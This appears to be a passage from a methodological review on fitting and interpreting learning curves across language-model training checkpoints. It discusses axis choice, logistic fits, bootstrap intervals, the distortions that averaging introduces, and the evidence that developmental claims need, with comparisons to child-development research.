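On an ordinary axis, the first model follows a straight line and the second makes two thirds of its progress in the first tenth of training. On a logarithmic axis, the second follows a straight line and the first stays near zero before shooting up. The reason is that

dy/d(log₁₀ t) = 2.3 · t · dy/dt,

so a logarithmic axis multiplies the slope by the number of tokens. Late gains look steeper and early ones flatter.

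The S-shape itself can depend on the axis. A logistic curve in log₁₀ tokens can be written in ordinary tokens as

y = 1 / (1 + (t₀/t)^(k/2.3)),

with t₀ as the midpoint. If k is below about 2.3, this curve is steepest at the very start and has no S-shape. If k is 4 and the midpoint is 100 billion tokens, it is steepest at about 47 billion.

Logarithmic axes are still useful when most change comes early. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* uses the logarithm of age for this reason.

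Changing the vertical axis has similar effects. *The developmental trajectories of working memory updating from early childhood to adolescence* fits a straight line to the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), against age. Converted to percentages, the line gives 41% at age 4, 57% at 8, 72% at 12 and 84% at 16, so progress that is steady in log-odds slows when measured in percentage points.

A skill crosses its threshold at the same checkpoint on any of these axes, as long as the threshold is converted too. Changing the axes therefore doesn't affect claims about when skills cross their thresholds or in what order, but it may affect claims about the shape or suddenness of a learning curve. Researchers who make claims about shape or suddenness should state which axes they used.

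### Fitted dates and their intervals

A fitted curve lets researchers estimate when a score crossed a threshold between two checkpoints. Yang and colleagues fitted a four-parameter logistic to each series of scores and solved for the point where it reached the threshold. To see how much this estimate depended on the test items, they resampled the items 300 times with replacement and refitted the curve each time. The middle 95% of the resulting estimates gave the interval. If a refitted curve levelled off below the threshold, they counted that resample as censored.

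The intervals include only resamples in which the curve crossed the threshold. This matters for OLMo-2-13B, whose fitted curve for writing the missing form crossed at 8.4 trillion tokens, well beyond the 5 trillion the model had seen. In 8% of the resamples, the curve never reached the threshold. A 95% interval leaves out only 2.5% at the upper end, so including those resamples would give it no upper limit.

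These intervals also cover only one source of error, and leave out the variation between seeds, the gaps between checkpoints and the chance that a logistic curve is the wrong shape. Even if a first estimate and a repeat are equally precise and measure the same thing, the repeat will fall outside the first 95% interval about one time in six, because both contain error. This makes the later date that Yang and colleagues found for OLMo-2-7B on new prompts less surprising.

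Comparing fitted dates with the scores themselves is a simple check. The table shows when each run rose above chance on the four-choice test.

| Run | First tested checkpoint above chance | Fitted crossing |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.7 trillion tokens | 1.79 trillion |
| OLMo-2-13B | 2.5 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
| OLMo-7B (April 2024) | 2.0 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.3 trillion | 1.0 trillion |
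| Comma | 818 billion | 660 billion |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.1 trillion | 7.6 trillion |

The fitted date should usually be a little earlier than the first tested checkpoint above chance, because that checkpoint comes after the true crossing. For SmolLM3-3B, the fitted date is 3.5 trillion tokens later, which suggests that a single logistic curve does not describe that run well around the crossing.

Other researchers compare whole fitted curves. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, used OLMo-2-7B's internal activity to predict brain scans of people listening to *The Little Prince*. During training, the predictions improved more for the left half of the brain than for the right. They fitted logistic curves to this difference and to each of the model's skills, then compared the midpoints and slopes to find which skill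 developed in step with the difference. The closest matches were tests of grammar and the model's ability to write well-formed sentences. Arithmetic, general knowledge and reasoning followed different curves.

The match in timing is convincing. It also appeared in two Pythia models, and in French and Chinese, where OLMo-2's grammar and the left–right difference both developed later than in English. The slopes are much less certain. The study used ten checkpoints, each with about 2.5 times as many tokens as the one before. The main transition happened between 5 and 13 billion tokens, which is roughly the gap between two neighboring checkpoints, so a slope of 11 per tenfold increase in tokens and a slope of 100 would fit almost equally well.

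Their overall measure of similarity also depends on the base of the logarithm, which is arbitrary. The measure treats midpoint and slope as coordinates and takes the straight-line distance between two curves. Suppose skill A differs from the brain measure only in midpoint, by half an order of magnitude, and skill B differs only in slope, by 2 per factor of ten. With base-10 logarithms the distances are 0.5 and 2, so A is closer. With natural logarithms they are 1.15 and 0.87, so B is closer. Reporting the differences in midpoint and slope separately would avoid this problem.

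### Curves that never flatten or turn back

A logistic fit needs data from where the curve levels off, because early in the climb a curve with a high ceiling and a late midpoint looks almost the same as one with a lower ceiling and an earlier midpoint. This happens, for example, when both curves have a rate of 4 per factor of ten.

| Tokens | Ceiling 100%, midpoint 1,000 billion | Ceiling 50%, midpoint 671 billion |
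|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 200 billion | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| 400 billion | 16.9% | 14.5% |
| 3,000 billion | 87.1% | 46.5% |

A researcher whose data stop at 200 billion tokens would need a very large test to tell the two models apart, even though one passes 70% at about 1.6 trillion tokens and the other never does. If the scores are still climbing at the last checkpoint, the ceiling, the midpoint and any later crossing are guesses that depend on the formula chosen for the curve.

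Reversals cause a different problem. If a score rises to 60% and falls back to 30%, a logistic curve may level off at about 45%, wrongly implying that the model never reached 50%. In such cases it is better to report the first and last 50% crossings in the measured scores, or to use a formula with a separate term for the dip, as Liu, Shen and colleagues did for Chinese grammar.

### Why an average can have a shape of its own

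Estes warned in 1956 that a group's average learning curve may not resemble any individual's curve, for example when people learn suddenly but at different times. How much the average differs also depends on the formula that describes the individual curves.

For some formulas, averaging individual curves gives a curve of the same form. If learner i follows aᵢ + bᵢx + cᵢx², the average is another quadratic whose coefficients are the averages of a, b and c, because the formula only adds up multiples of its parameters. The logistic formula has the midpoint and rate inside an exponential, so an average of different logistic curves is generally not logistic.

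Suppose again that a skill is steep, with k = 40, and that its midpoint varies between seeds around 100 billion tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in log10 tokens. Each run climbs from 10% to 90% as its training tokens increase by a factor of 1.3, but the average over many runs needs a factor of about 3.4, from roughly 55 to 183 billion tokens. Anyone who fitted a curve to the average would greatly underestimate how quickly each run learned.

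Averaging can even change the type of curve. Suppose each learner's error falls exponentially, as exp(−λt), and the rates λ follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The average error is then

∫ exp(−λt) · exp(−λ) dλ = 1 / (1 + t), with λ running from 0 to infinity.

At t = 9 the average error is still 10%, while a learner with the average rate has an error of 0.01%, because the slowest learners account for most of the error late in the curve. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* cites simulations in which averages of several kinds of individual curve resembled power laws. This may explain why group data seemed to support power laws while individual data supported exponentials.

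The same problem affects evidence against sudden change. In *Modelling vocabulary growth from birth to young adulthood*, Moore and ten Bosch (2009) found that a single growth function fit data from almost 1,800 children well, and concluded there was little evidence for a separate vocabulary spurt. But if the data are pooled across children, spurts at different ages could also produce a smooth curve. Ganger and Brent's child-by-child fits are therefore the better test.

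### What each kind of claim needs

Different kinds of developmental claims need different evidence. In the last column, "synthesis" marks standards drawn from the combined evidence on infants and models rather than from any single study.

| Claim | Checkpoints | Seeds | Test items and scores | Rival curves or explanations | Intervention | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Order:** A comes before B | At least one between the two crossings | One for a single run, five or more for a training method | Comparable thresholds, repeated on new items | A tie, or a stricter test for B | None | Synthesis |
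| **Date:** A appears at about t | Dense around t, starting well before it | Enough for a median, a spread and a failure rate | Enough questions to locate the crossing, and several thresholds | A later loss of the skill, or a date beyond the data | None | Checkpoints from Adolph and colleagues, the rest synthesis |
| **Abruptness:** A appears suddenly | Several inside the rise, or only an upper limit on its length | Several, examined one by one | A continuous score as well as pass or fail | A gradual curve with equally many parameters | None | Rival curve from Ganger and Brent, the rest synthesis |
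| **Shape:** A follows a certain curve | Dense throughout, including after the peak | Several, aligned before averaging | Separate subtests and stated axes | Straight, S-shaped and reversing curves | None | Checkpoints from Adolph and Robinson, the rest synthesis |
| **Cause:** A helps produce B | Enough to compare the conditions over time | Several per condition | A test unlike the training material | General damage, extra practice or a common cause | Change A during training, with a matched control | Synthesis |

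Five seeds is a modest minimum for a claim that A comes before B. If either were equally likely to come first, all five runs would match a prediction made in advance about 3% of the time. A claim about a single run doesn't need other seeds, but it still needs new test items. In OLMo-2-7B, Yang and colleagues chose the attention heads that most favoured each answer on one set of prompts, then measured them on another. The heads for the correct answer overtook the others at 630 billion tokens. With the two prompt sets swapped, the crossover came at 1.68 trillion.

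Causal claims need the most careful controls. Yang and colleagues gave a larger SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, practice documents for looking up endings, and it then wrote the missing form on 99% of prompts. They trained other versions on the same schedule and otherwise the same text, but replaced the practice documents with ordinary passages that define a term and later use it. Those versions stayed at about 1%, as did a version trained without either the practice documents or the replacement passages, so reading definitions was not enough.

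The experiment on the smaller SmolLM2 was also meant to test whether practice with missing combinations worked faster than practice with combinations already shown. Both versions had passed every threshold by the first saved checkpoint, after 50 million tokens, so the experiment could not show which was faster.
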